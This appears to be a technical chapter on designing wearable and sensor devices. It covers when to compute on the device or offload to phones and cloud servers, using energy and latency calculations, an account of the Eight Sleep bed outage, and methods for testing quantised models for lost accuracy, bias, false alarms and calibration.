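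For the wristband, the choice of chip could determine whether the airbag belt is possible. Running the model every 0.15 seconds took an average of 7.2 milliwatts, but a new battery can supply only 4.4 for a week. On the small vibration network, NXP's chip used about a tenth of the energy of the microcontroller without an NPU. The same reduction on the wristband would cut the average to about 1.2 milliwatts, low enough even for an old, cold battery.

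That calculation assumes that the chip sleeps between runs and uses no energy to wake. Millar and colleagues measured the NXP chip idling at about 23.5 milliwatts, which would empty the cell in 31 hours, but they did not test its deeper sleep modes. Waking can also use more energy than the run itself. The STM32N6 board used 1.7 millijoules each time it woke, which averages 11 milliwatts at the belt's pace. To stay within the budget, the wristband's chip would have to use less than about 0.5 millijoules per wake with a new battery, and less than about 0.06 with an old, cold one.

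The belt also has a hard deadline, so an average running time is not enough. Fanariotis and colleagues recommend using the worst-case time for safety-critical systems, and they checked their timings at different supply voltages and temperatures. A designer should use the longest run measured on the finished wristband, with the radio active and the battery low and cold, and leave the airbag out if that run misses the deadline.

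## Decide what to compute on the device, nearby or in the cloud

If no affordable chip can run the model in time, the device can send its data to an edge server, which is a larger computer nearby such as a phone or home hub, or to a cloud data centre. Engineers call this offloading. A wristband that offloads can use a model thousands of times larger than its own flash memory could hold, but it needs energy for the radio and time for the round trip, and it stops working if anything between it and the server fails.

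### Check the energy and the delay

Offloading saves energy only if

E_connect + n × e + E_wait < E_local + r × E_report

On the left, n is the number of bits to send, e is the energy per bit, E_connect is the energy needed to wake the radio and join the network, and E_wait is the energy needed to keep the radio on afterwards. On the right, E_local is the energy used for local inference, including preparing the input. A sensor that computes everything itself may still have to report results, so the last term includes r, the share of results it reports, and E_report, the energy used per report.

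The round trip also has to meet the deadline:

set-up + n / data rate + time at the server + time for the reply ≤ deadline

The designer should use values for busy periods in this formula, because a device that meets its deadline on average can still miss it when the network is busy. For language models in the cloud, *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a network round trip of 50 to more than 500 milliseconds and a server queue wait of 100 milliseconds to more than 4 seconds. The wristband's airbag belt allows 50 milliseconds to run the model, so a model in the cloud cannot trigger it in time, but the call for help can wait a few seconds.

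Setting up a wireless connection can take longer than the rest of the process. Jenhani, Bensalem and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Split Learning Latency in TinyML-Based IoT Systems*, measured set-up times between two ESP32-S3 boards 10 centimetres apart. Bluetooth took 6.4 seconds and Wi-Fi at least 2.1 seconds, while ESP-NOW, a short-range protocol that works without a connection, took 0.05 seconds. A device that switches its radio off to save energy has this delay each time it reconnects.

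### Work one second of sound through the energy test

One second of sound at 16,000 readings a second and 16 bits per reading is 256,000 bits, or 32,000 bytes.

In *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025) measured a chip for Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range form of Bluetooth that most wearables use. Sending 12,000 bytes a second, the highest rate they tested, added 2.64 milliwatts, or about 27 nanojoules per bit. Sound needs a higher rate, so its energy use has to be extrapolated. Streaming it would take 5.6 millijoules per second if only the energy for the extra bits is added, or 7 if the total grows in proportion to the data rate.

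Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* that sending two seconds of sound over LTE-M, a long-range mobile phone network for small devices, took 3.47 joules. Sending the data itself took 1.87 joules, or 3.7 microjoules per bit, more than a hundred times the Bluetooth figure. The device used almost all the rest while waiting about ten seconds for the network to release the connection. Sending one second of sound would halve the energy used for the data but not for the wait, so the total would be about 2.5 joules.

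| What the device does with one second of sound | Energy |
|---|---|
| Streams it over Bluetooth | 5.6 to 7 mJ |
| Sends it over LTE-M | about 2,500 mJ |
| Classifies bird song on an ESP32-S3 | about 19 mJ |
| Recognises a keyword on an 80 MHz microcontroller | 5.1 mJ |
| Recognises a keyword on Syntiant's NDP120 | about 0.035 mJ |

Karic and colleagues measured the energy the bird classifier used and found that it took 37.8 millijoules for two seconds of sound. The keyword figures come from Zhang and colleagues and Somvanshi and colleagues, as cited in earlier sections.

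On any of these chips, local inference uses less than a hundredth of the energy needed to send the sound over the long-range network. Over Bluetooth, streaming saves energy only if the local model uses more than about 6 millijoules per second of sound. The ESP32-S3 would use about a third as much energy if it could stream the sound through a radio as efficient as the one that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. The 80 MHz microcontroller would use about the same energy either way, and the NDP120 would save no energy by sending raw sound.

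LoRaWAN, a long-range network that anyone can set up without a phone operator, is too slow to carry the sound. At its fastest setting in the comparison, 5,500 bits a second, one second of sound would take 47 seconds to send. The rules limit each device to transmitting less than 1% of the time, so it would need well over an hour for each second of sound. LoRaWAN can send a one-byte answer, though, which took 0.24 joules at a medium-range setting. The same byte took about 1.5 joules over LTE-M, again mostly for the wait.

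The choice of network for sending the result therefore matters almost as much as the choice to compute locally. If the bird sensor classifies locally and sends a LoRaWAN report after every recording, it uses 0.28 joules per recording on computing and radio, compared with 3.47 joules for sending the sound. If it reports only one recording in ten, this falls to 0.06 joules. The microphone uses another 0.28 joules to record two seconds of sound, which is then more than 80% of the total, so a better model or radio would save little energy.

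Karic and colleagues estimated how long a 12.95 watt-hour battery, which has 17 times the capacity of the wristband's, would last in a device that records sound every 15 seconds. It would last 1.6 days if the device sent all the sound, and 11 days if the device classified the sound itself and reported each result. The relative difference shrinks as recordings become less frequent. For a camera that photographs a plant once a day, the estimates were 15 and 25 years respectively. Both are longer than the battery is likely to survive, so the camera's designer can choose for reasons other than battery life.

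These figures also depend on the network operator and the signal. The ten-second wait came from a setting on one German operator's LTE-M network, while another operator's NB-IoT network released the device after two seconds. When Karic and colleagues weakened the signal by 30 decibels, the energy to send two seconds of sound rose by 16% on LTE-M and 40% on NB-IoT. The protocol matters even more, since one that split the recording into blocks of about 1 KB and waited for confirmation of each took 12.1 joules instead of 3.5. A designer should measure the energy the radio uses on the device's actual network, where the signal is weakest.

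### Send the raw data to a larger model

In the simplest arrangement, the device sends all the data it records and waits for the answer. This suits cases where the model is far too large for the device and sending data takes little energy.

In *LiteEMG-FM*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a network with about 8 million weights to recognise gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. They ran it in three ways with an ESP32-S3, Bluetooth and a server, processing three seconds of signal at a time.

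| Arrangement | Time | Power while active |
|---|---|---|
| Send the raw signal | 65 ms | 240 mW |
| Run the first layers, send their output | 5.9 s | 387 mW |
| Run everything on the device | 16.9 s | 422 mW |

Running the whole network on the device takes 17 seconds for three seconds of signal, so the device could never keep up, and each run uses about 7.1 joules. The split version falls behind too. The 65-millisecond delay for sending the raw signal is possible only if the device sends most of it while still recording, because three seconds of signal make 234 KB, which Bluetooth needs at least 0.94 seconds to carry at its peak rate of 2 million bits a second. Even if the chip draws 240 milliwatts for the full three seconds, it uses 0.72 joules, about a tenth of the energy for local inference. Wu and colleagues add a small detector on the device so that the radio can stay off while the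 muscles rest.

A small model on a suitable chip reverses the result. Ibrahim and colleagues, four of whom work for the chip maker NXP, designed a network for a chest patch that detects signs of heart disease in the heart's electrical signal and sounds. Running the network once a second used 0.086 milliwatts on the NPU of an NXP chip and 0.606 on its main processor. Streaming data over Bluetooth used 0.31 milliwatts at 512 bytes a second and 1.145 at 2,048. Local inference on the NPU used less power than every stream except the smallest, 128 bytes a second, which used about the same. On the main processor, local inference would break even with streaming at roughly 1,000 bytes a second, based on interpolation.

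This comparison leaves out a way to offload that uses less energy. The patch records at a high rate, but after it thins out the signal, the network needs only about 171 new bytes a second. Those fit in one Bluetooth packet, as the 128-byte stream does, so sending them should use about as much energy as running the network on the NPU. The phone could then run the network at full precision, which classified 97.5% of recordings correctly, compared with 90.6% for the 8-bit version on the chip. On this evidence, a patch that always has a phone nearby would do better to send the thinned signal than to run the network itself.

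A device that usually finds nothing can save most of the radio's energy by sending only occasionally. *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System*, a 2026 paper on a sensor for bleeding in the gut, reports a measured charge use of 0.091 microampere-hours per minute with local inference and 5.14 when the sensor sent its raw data. Nine minutes of local inference and one transmission used 5.96 microampere-hours, compared with 51.35 for ten transmissions.

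### Count privacy and running costs

Sending raw sensor data off a device exposes more about the user than sending only the computed result. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025), which covers devices worn in or on the ear, lists breathing sounds, brain signals and sound from inside the ear as data that can expose a person's health or behaviour. A cough counter that sends one number an hour exposes far less than one that streams a bedroom's sound to a server, where the company can store it and a thief can steal it. Using the user's phone as an edge server to process the sound falls between the two, because the recording leaves the device but can stay with the user.

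Streaming continuous sound at 32,000 bytes a second uses 2.8 GB a day. Mobile networks generally require a subscription and often charge by volume, and the manufacturer has to pay for servers for as long as customers use the product. Local inference avoids most of these costs after the sale.

If a device runs inference locally and then discards the recording, nobody can check the answer, as Karic and colleagues point out, and the developer has no data from which to improve the model. Keeping a short recording of each alarm, with the owner's consent, is a reasonable compromise.

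### Send features or split the network

The device can also do part of the work and send a smaller intermediate result. In the simplest version, it extracts features, which are numbers that summarise the data. For sound, these usually describe the energy in each frequency band. Ten one-byte features every 20 milliseconds make 500 bytes a second, 64 times less than the raw sound.

Sending features instead of raw data reduces the radio's share of the energy but may save little overall. In the bird classifier of Karic and colleagues, computing the features took about 88% of the energy of local inference. The network itself took less than 2.5%, or about 0.9 millijoules for two seconds of sound. Sending 1,000 bytes of features at the Bluetooth rates above would take about 0.6 millijoules. Once the device has computed the features, it might as well run the network too, unless the server has a better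 model.

Splitting a network takes the same idea further. The device runs the layers up to some point k and sends the activations, and the server runs the remaining layers. The delay is

T(k) = time for layers 1 to k on the device + size of layer k's output / data rate + time for the remaining layers on the server

and the designer looks for the k that makes it smallest, or does the same with the device's energy. Sending raw data and running everything locally are the two extremes. Neurosurgeon, which *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Partition* (2023) dates to 2017, is the best-known early system of this kind. It is a small scheduler that, as *A Survey on Collaborative DNN Inference for Edge Intelligence* (2022) describes, automatically divides a network between a phone and the cloud.

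The best place to split a network depends on its shape. Jenhani and colleagues tried three places to split MobileNetV2, an image network, between their two boards. The table gives the best time for each kind of link. The Wi-Fi column is for UDP, a protocol that does not confirm delivery.

| Cut | Bytes to send | Wi-Fi | ESP-NOW | Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (block 2) | 150,528 | 84 ms | 1,897 ms | 7,306 ms |
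| Late (block 15) | 2,744 | 1.4 ms | 35 ms | 149 ms |
| Later (block 16) | 5,488 | 3.2 ms | 69 ms | 273 ms |

After the early cut, the device has to send exactly as many bytes as a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains, so the work it has done doesn't reduce the amount of data it transmits. After the late cuts it sends little, but it has already done most of the arithmetic. At the cut in block 16, the first board computed for 3.05 seconds and the second for 0.44, so replacing the second board with a much faster server would have saved at most 0.44 seconds.

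The best place to split a network between the device and the server also depends on the link and the server. In *Autodidactic Neurosurgeon* (2021), with an uplink of 12 million bits a second, splitting VGG16, an older and much larger image network, at its first fully connected layer reduced the delay by about 30% compared with running it all on the device or all on the server. With a slower, busier server, the best choice was to run the whole network on the device. A split that the manufacturer fixes in the factory may therefore be a poor fit for the customer's connection.

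Splitting the computation makes most sense when the device can quickly reduce a lot of data to very little. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) considers a wearable that reduces each camera frame to 128 numbers of 8 bits, or about 31,000 bits per second at 30 frames a second. Sending this over Bluetooth would take 0.58 milliwatts, based on a chip's data sheet figure of 19 nanojoules per bit. Wi-R, which sends signals through the wearer's body at 0.12 nanojoules per bit, would take 0.004 milliwatts.

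Wu and colleagues say their split also improves privacy, since the server never receives the raw muscle signal. But intermediate activations can still reveal a good deal about the person, so a designer should treat them as personal data unless an attempt to reconstruct the signal from them has failed.

### Stop early when the answer is clear

A network that can stop early has small extra output layers, called early exits, partway through. The device stops at the first one whose highest output score, called the confidence, reaches a threshold. With one early exit, the expected energy is

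E = E_first + (1 − q) × E_rest

where q is the share of inputs that stop at the exit. If the first part takes 0.4 millijoules, the rest takes 0.6 and 70% of inputs stop early, the average is 0.58 millijoules instead of 1.

Early exits lower the average running time but not the worst case. The deadline test still has to use the time for the whole network, because any input may be difficult. Early exits can also be used in a network split between device and cloud. SPINN, a system that the 2022 survey describes, does this and produces answers progressively, so a device can have a provisional answer before the server replies and can use it if the reply never comes.

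### Answer locally and send on the doubtful cases

A device can also run a complete small model and ask a larger one only when in doubt. The literature calls this hierarchical inference. It resembles the wake-up cascade, except that the larger model sits at the other end of a radio link. For each input the device

1. runs its own model and reads the confidence;
2. keeps the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold;
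3. otherwise sends the input to the server and uses the server's answer.

The expected energy per input is

E = E_local + s × E_send

where s is the share of inputs that the device sends. This beats sending everything as long as s is below 1 − E_local / E_send. For the bird classifier and LTE-M the limit is 99%, so the arrangement saves energy in practically every case. If sending takes less energy than the local model, as it may over Bluetooth, the limit is negative and the device only wastes energy by trying first.

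*Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (2023) sets the threshold by cost. A wrong answer that the device keeps costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and sending costs a fixed amount β between 0 and 1. If the confidence p were the true probability of being right, and the server never made mistakes, the device should send whenever

1 − p > β

With β at 0.1, the wristband would send every input it classifies with a confidence below 0.9. This rule treats all mistakes alike, but a missed fall is much worse than a false alarm, so the wristband should need far more confidence to accept "no fall" than to accept "fall".

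*The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge* (2023) acknowledges that hierarchical inference at first seems infeasible, because a device generally cannot know whether its own answer is good enough. Small models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. *Improved Decision Module Selection for Hierarchical Inference in Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2024) therefore calibrates the scores, rescaling them to match measured accuracy, before choosing the confidence threshold.

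Suppose a sensor classifies 1,000 sounds and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of those mistakes fall below the confidence threshold, along with 100 correct answers, so the device sends 160 sounds to a server. A server that is right 98% of the time gets about three of them wrong. The other 40 mistakes are never sent, so the system makes about 43 in all, and even a perfect server would leave 40. With the energy figures for the bird classifier and LTE-M, the sensor would use about 0.6 joules per sound, a sixth of the energy needed to send everything. A larger cloud model would barely improve the system's accuracy, so the designer should raise the threshold or improve the small model instead.

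Some systems adjust the threshold while the device is in use. *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) does this by modelling how the local model's accuracy changes with its confidence. The device gets the server's answer only for the inputs it sends, so it can't discover its confident mistakes unless it also sends a few randomly chosen inputs on which it is confident. A designer should allow for these extra transmissions.

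False alarms can greatly increase a device's energy use. The 8-bit network in the chest patch wrongly flagged 10.3% of healthy recordings. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated a deliberately pessimistic case in which the patch makes one decision a second and uploads 30 seconds of data for every false alarm. It would make about 8,900 uploads a day, using 23.6 joules, compared with 7.4 joules for running the network. The total of 31 joules is below the 99 to 228 joules they give for continuous streaming. A fixed daily limit on uploads would still protect the battery if a loose sensor made every reading look doubtful.

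### Start the reply on the device

In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Washington and Meta split each reply between the device and the cloud. A micro language model with 8 to 30 million weights writes the first four to eight words on the device, while a large cloud model receives the question and an instruction to continue the sentence. The user reads the opening words while waiting for the cloud model.

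On an Orange Pi, a small computer that runs Linux, a version with 28 million weights produced its first token in 45 milliseconds and its first four words in 55. Published figures for the usual wait for a cloud model range from 0.2 to more than 5 seconds. Each token took 31 millijoules, against 141 for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights. Eight words take about two seconds to read, so the method hides a typical cloud delay but not the longest ones.

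The device shows the opening words of a reply immediately and cannot retract them, so the cloud model has to correct any mistakes. It had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. In a test with 15 people, participants preferred the combined reply in 28% of comparisons and the cloud model's own reply in 23%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also preferred corrections that did not point out the mistake to ones that began with the word "Correction". Leaving a mistake unmentioned is harmless in small talk but would be dangerous in a reply about the dose of a medicine, and Cheng and colleagues recommend explicit corrections where accuracy matters most.

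Cheng and colleagues used an Orange Pi as a stand-in for a wearable, but it is much more powerful than a watch's microcontroller. The children's story model that Ngo put on a microcontroller needed 1.15 seconds per token, so four words would take more than four seconds, and the cloud's reply would usually arrive first. Cheng's method also sends every question to the cloud, so it offers no privacy, and without a connection the reply ends after a few words.

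### A bed that needed a data centre

Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover that heats and cools the sleeper with water, for more than $2,000. It also sells a base that raises and lowers the bed. Owners control both through a phone app. In October 2025 the app communicated with the bed over the Internet, through servers at Amazon Web Services.

At 2:48 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 October, Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia began to fail. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that updates the Internet addresses of a database service, DynamoDB. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. One had fallen far behind and wrote an old list over a newer one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address, so other programs, including many of Amazon's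 own, could not find it. Engineers restored the addresses by 5:25 a.m., but the backlog disrupted other services until 5:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after the failure began.

The beds had no offline mode. Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025) reported that they stayed at the last active setting. One owner's bed was locked nine degrees above room temperature. Some beds stopped cooling and others did not respond at all. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some people could not recline their beds from a sitting position and that one woman had to unplug hers. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted a user who could not change the morning alarm, and another who wrote that one side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down.

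Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised that evening and promised to make the beds outage-proof. On Tuesday the company began releasing an "outage mode", which lets the app connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth when the cloud is unavailable. Co-founder Alexandra Zatarain said owners can then use the app to turn the bed on and off, change the temperature and flatten the base. She did not mention the alarm. The company also reported that day that all its systems had recovered.

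The bed failed because commands could reach it only through a distant data centre, even though the phone was in the same room as the pump, heater and motor. Computing power was not the problem, since setting a temperature takes almost no arithmetic. Bluetooth restored the most important controls within about a day, which suggests that the hardware could have supported them all along.

### Decide what still works without the link

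Offloading removes the limit on computing, but it works only when every part of the route is available at once. If the parts fail independently, their availabilities multiply. For example, if the phone is in range 99% of the time, the home Internet connection works 99.5% of the time and the cloud service 99.9%, the whole route works 98.4% of the time and is down for almost six days a year. The arrangements differ in what the device can still do when the route is down.

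| Arrangement | What remains without the link |
|---|---|
| Send raw data | No answers |
| Send features, or split the network | No answers, though the device has spent the energy |
| Early exit, with later layers on a server | Answers to the clear cases, uncertain ones for the rest |
| Answer locally, send doubtful cases | An answer to everything, without help on the hardest cases |
| Start the reply on the device | The first few words |

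For a wristband that detects falls, working without the phone can matter more than saving energy. The band's accelerometer produces 300 bytes a second. Sending this data to a phone over Bluetooth would take less than 0.31 milliwatts, while running the model on the band takes 1 milliwatt, so streaming would extend the battery life from about 20 days to about 38. But the band would then miss a fall in the bathroom at night if the phone was charging in another room. The designer should run the model on the band and use the phone only for a second opinion on doubtful cases. If the phone has not replied after, say, five seconds, the band should treat the case as a fall, buzz, and give the wearer the chance to cancel. The call for help also needs a route that does not depend on the phone, such as a long-range radio in the band.

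A fallback also has to start when the server gives a bad answer, not only when it gives none. During the October outage, Amazon's support site switched to another region as planned. It could also bypass the system that looks up customers' accounts if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours. A designer should therefore test the device with the phone switched off, with the router unplugged, and with replies that arrive too late or make no sense.

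## Check what the smaller model has lost

A device without a network connection depends on its own small model, so the designer needs to know where that model does worse than the full-size one it came from. Average accuracy, the share of test cases a model gets right, is a poor guide. Compression can fix about as many mistakes as it introduces, which leaves the average almost unchanged even though many answers differ.

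Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared converted models with their originals case by case. Quantising ResNet-50 to 8 bits with one common tool lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points but changed 4.07% of its answers, or about 320 of 7,854 pictures. The 8-bit model corrected 102 of the original's mistakes, made 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another on the remaining hundred or so pictures. Versions converted at 32 bits matched the original on every picture, so the rounding caused the changes. Two 8-bit copies that Rane calibrated on different pictures gave different answers in 3.44% of cases. A developer who quantises a model again for an update should therefore repeat the tests.

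The same thing happens in small language models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion weights answered 49.6% of questions correctly in its original form and 49.5% at 8 bits, but 5% of its answers changed. At about 6 bits per weight it answered 49.8% correctly, although almost one in six of its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's.

### Find out who loses most

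*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of this problem. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 copies of an image classifier for each level of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but for 170 of the 1,000 categories the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average. Removing 90% of the weights raised that number to 637, while quantising to 8-bit integers affected 119. The losses were larger than the gains and affected fewer categories. The researchers concluded that compression most harms rare and unusual cases.

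Newer tests support part of that conclusion. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) quantised the weights of networks that classify skin lesions and compared accuracy for women, men and patients of unrecorded sex. DeiT-Tiny, a small network, had an average accuracy of 81.3% and an accuracy of 81.0% for the worst-served group, and neither figure changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits the average rose to 81.4%, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell to 79.1%. The average accuracy of another network, TinyViT, fell from 84.8% to 53.3% at 4 bits. Further training, with about 5 bits per weight, raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy for the worst-served group to 82.9%.

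Pruning can also widen existing gaps between groups of speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) estimates the time people spend correcting a speech recogniser's errors, assuming five seconds per error. Pruning half the weights raised the extra correction work for the worst-served group from about 30 minutes per hour of speech to about 64.

Rare cases do not always lose most, however. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Mild compression preserved common and rare facts at similar rates, and stronger compression often removed a larger share of the common ones. Confidence also often remained high for answers that compression had made wrong. All these models are far larger than anything on a microcontroller, so the results show what to test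 for but not how much a small device will lose. On this evidence, quantising to 8 bits is usually the mildest option, but a designer cannot tell from the average which users it will harm.

### Compare the two models on the finished device

The designer should start by running the same recorded inputs through the full model on a PC and the small model on the device. Someone should then look at every input that only the full model got right, because the small model's mistakes on those inputs are the ones that compression introduced.

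A simulation on a PC is not enough to check the small model, because processors round differently. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier with the same scales on several processors. When two processors used the same integer arithmetic routines, their predictions matched on all 1,000 test pictures. When the routines differed, the predictions matched on only 958 to 965, although accuracy was about the same. With the 32-bit version, they matched on all 1,000 in every comparison. On one Qualcomm NPU, the software ignored the scales in the model file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% even though the program compiled and ran without an error.

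Different chips can give the same results. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports bit-identical 8-bit outputs on different ARM processors with another software library, but not on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs. Neither study covered microcontrollers, which typically use other libraries, so developers have to test the model on their own chip.

Rane proposes a version of the comparison that uses only 200 inputs. Before converting the model, the developer picks the 200 on which the full model's two highest scores are closest, since rounding is most likely to change those answers. At least one of these answers changed in each of the 40 conversions of image models that altered 0.5% or more of all answers, and none changed in the exact conversions. In one 8-bit ResNet-50, 51 of the 200 answers changed, compared with 10 for 200 randomly chosen inputs.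 For the wristband, 200 three-second windows take up 180 KB, which is easy to send over a cable.

Even when the two models' scores match closely, their individual answers still need to be compared. *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers* describes an 8-bit heart-rhythm classifier for the ATmega328P that kept more than 99% of its original performance. Its outputs had a squared correlation of 0.992 with those of the full model. Some answers could still have changed near the boundary between a normal and a dangerous rhythm, where changes matter most.

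### Test rare and costly cases separately

Next, the designer should count each kind of error separately. Suppose a test set for the wristband has 10,000 windows of movement, 100 of which contain a fall.

| Model | Missed falls, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 95 | 99.0% |
| Small | 20 | 80 | 99.0% |

The small model is as accurate as the full model but misses four times as many falls. Sensitivity, the share of real events that a model detects, fell from 95% to 80%, while specificity, the share of uneventful cases in which a model correctly raises no alarm, rose slightly. Compression has shifted the balance between the two, but the designer may be able to restore it by lowering the score at which the small model reports a fall. The designer should therefore choose that threshold using the small model's results, not the full model's.

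The designer should calculate both figures for each kind of fall, such as a trip, a slide from a chair or a roll out of bed, and for each group of wearers. Small groups give weak evidence, because a model that misses none of n test falls could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty falls without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. Recordings of young volunteers falling onto mats are also weak evidence that the model will detect an 85-year-old sliding slowly down a wall.

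### Test with the real sensor, as people wear it

A small model may lose more accuracy than a large one when the input is noisy. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested versions of YOLO12, a network that finds objects in pictures. On clean pictures, the smallest version scored 0.405 out of 1 at full precision and 0.333 at 8 bits. Light noise reduced the full-precision model's score by 24.5%, to about 0.306, and the 8-bit model's by 29.4%, to about 0.235. Blur reduced both models' scores by about 13%. Calibrating the 8-bit models on a mixture of clean and damaged pictures made almost no difference, except in the largest version.

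Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, found no such consistent pattern in 26 crowd-counting networks tested with 23 kinds of image damage. Quantising to 8 bits made some networks more robust and others less, and accuracy on clean pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones. The counting error also depended heavily on the kind of damage. At full precision, blurring the distant part of the scene raised it by 99% on average, while shadows raised it by 11.5%. Quantising to 4 bits gives more reason to worry, because *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit DeiT networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures but dropped substantially under the worst damage.

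For the wristband, the final test recordings should come from the production sensor, in its case and on people's wrists. Some problems are easy to simulate beforehand. The designer can record the sensor's noise while the band lies still and add it to existing recordings. If somebody wears the band the other way round, two of the three axes change sign, which one line of code can imitate. Sensor clocks also drift. If the model was trained on 50 readings a second and the sensor delivers 47, an arm that swings twice a second appears to swing 2.13 times. A loose strap is harder to simulate, so the designer needs recordings from people wearing one.

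Settings like these may affect some users more than others. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) examines the audio sample rate, the preprocessing and the amount of pruning as possible sources of bias in keyword recognisers. The tests with the real sensor should therefore use the same groups of wearers as the tests of rare cases.

### Count the false alarms in a day

A model that makes a decision every second makes 86,400 a day. At a specificity of 99.9%, the expected number of false alarms is

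86,400 × (1 − 0.999) = 86.4 a day

If the wearer falls once in 100 days, there are about 8,600 false alarms for every real fall. Reducing false alarms to one a month would require a specificity of about 99.99996%, and the designer would need three months of wear without a single false alarm to confirm it. Even the MLPerf Tiny streaming test allows up to 24 false alarms an hour, or 576 a day.

Voting reduces false alarms by requiring several detections before the device raises an alarm. The table assumes a fall is visible in three decisions in a row, each with a 95% chance of detecting it. One column treats false detections as independent, and the other assumes each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next second.

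| Rule for an alarm | Falls detected | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, errors that last | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 99.99% | 86 | 43 | none |
| Two out of three | 99.3% | 0.17 | 22 | at least 1 s |
| Two in a row | 94.8% | 0.09 | 22 | at least 1 s |
| Three in a row | 85.7% | 0.00009 | 11 | 2 s |

Requiring three detections in a row would cause one false alarm in about 32 years if errors were independent, but 11 a day if errors persisted from one window to the next. The second case is more realistic, because someone who is clapping or hammering usually keeps at it for several seconds, and neighbouring windows often share some readings. The designer should therefore test the voting rule on recordings of whole ordinary days instead of multiplying probabilities.

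A two-second delay hardly matters for a call for help, but the airbag belt has only 0.3 seconds. To get two detections in that time, the band would have to run the model every 0.075 seconds. This would raise its average power from 7.2 to about 13.8 milliwatts, three times what a new battery can supply for a week.

### A watch that calls an ambulance

Google has published the alarm rate of a Pixel Watch 3 feature that detects a stopped pulse and calls the emergency services. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) explains that the watch first looks for a sudden drop in its optical pulse signal while the wrist is still. A machine learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and the watch switches on extra lights and detectors to look for a weak pulse. If all three steps point to a lost pulse, the watch vibrates and shows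 a message, and later adds a sound. The wearer can cancel by pressing a button or moving the arm. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call. The whole process runs on the watch, and the first step uses sensors that are usually on already.

*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years and a sensitivity of 67%. The researchers measured sensitivity on volunteers after cutting off blood flow to the wrist with a tourniquet, since nobody can collect data from hundreds of real cardiac arrests on demand. In one of the studies, the check-in message appeared 16 times and wearers cancelled it all but once, which prevented most of the mistaken calls.

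A single event is weak evidence for a rate, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between one mistaken call in four years and one in more than 800 years. At the measured rate, a million wearers would cause about 46,000 mistaken calls a year. Missing a third of cases to keep that number down is defensible, because the feature is for people who collapse alone and would otherwise get no help. In the Seattle area, 4% of people survive a cardiac arrest that nobody sees, compared with 20% when there is a witness.

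Watches that look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, have a lower specificity per check. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* combines published studies and finds an average of 96%, with brands ranging from 79% to 100%. If 1,000 people each take one test and ten of them have the condition, about 38 healthy people get a warning, along with at most ten who have the condition. That is tolerable if the warning leads to a proper heart recording, but the warning alone would be a poor reason to start treatment.

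### Check what the confidence score means

Early exits, voting and requests for help from a server often depend on the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. (This is separate from the calibration step in quantisation.) To measure the mismatch, developers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute

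calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90% on 800 of 1,000 answers, and an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50% on the other 200, its expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Temperature scaling is the correction that needs the least computation and memory. The device divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number T before converting them to probabilities. If the two raw scores are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the answers don't change, and the device stores only one extra number. The developer should choose T using the 8-bit model's own outputs on data not used in training.

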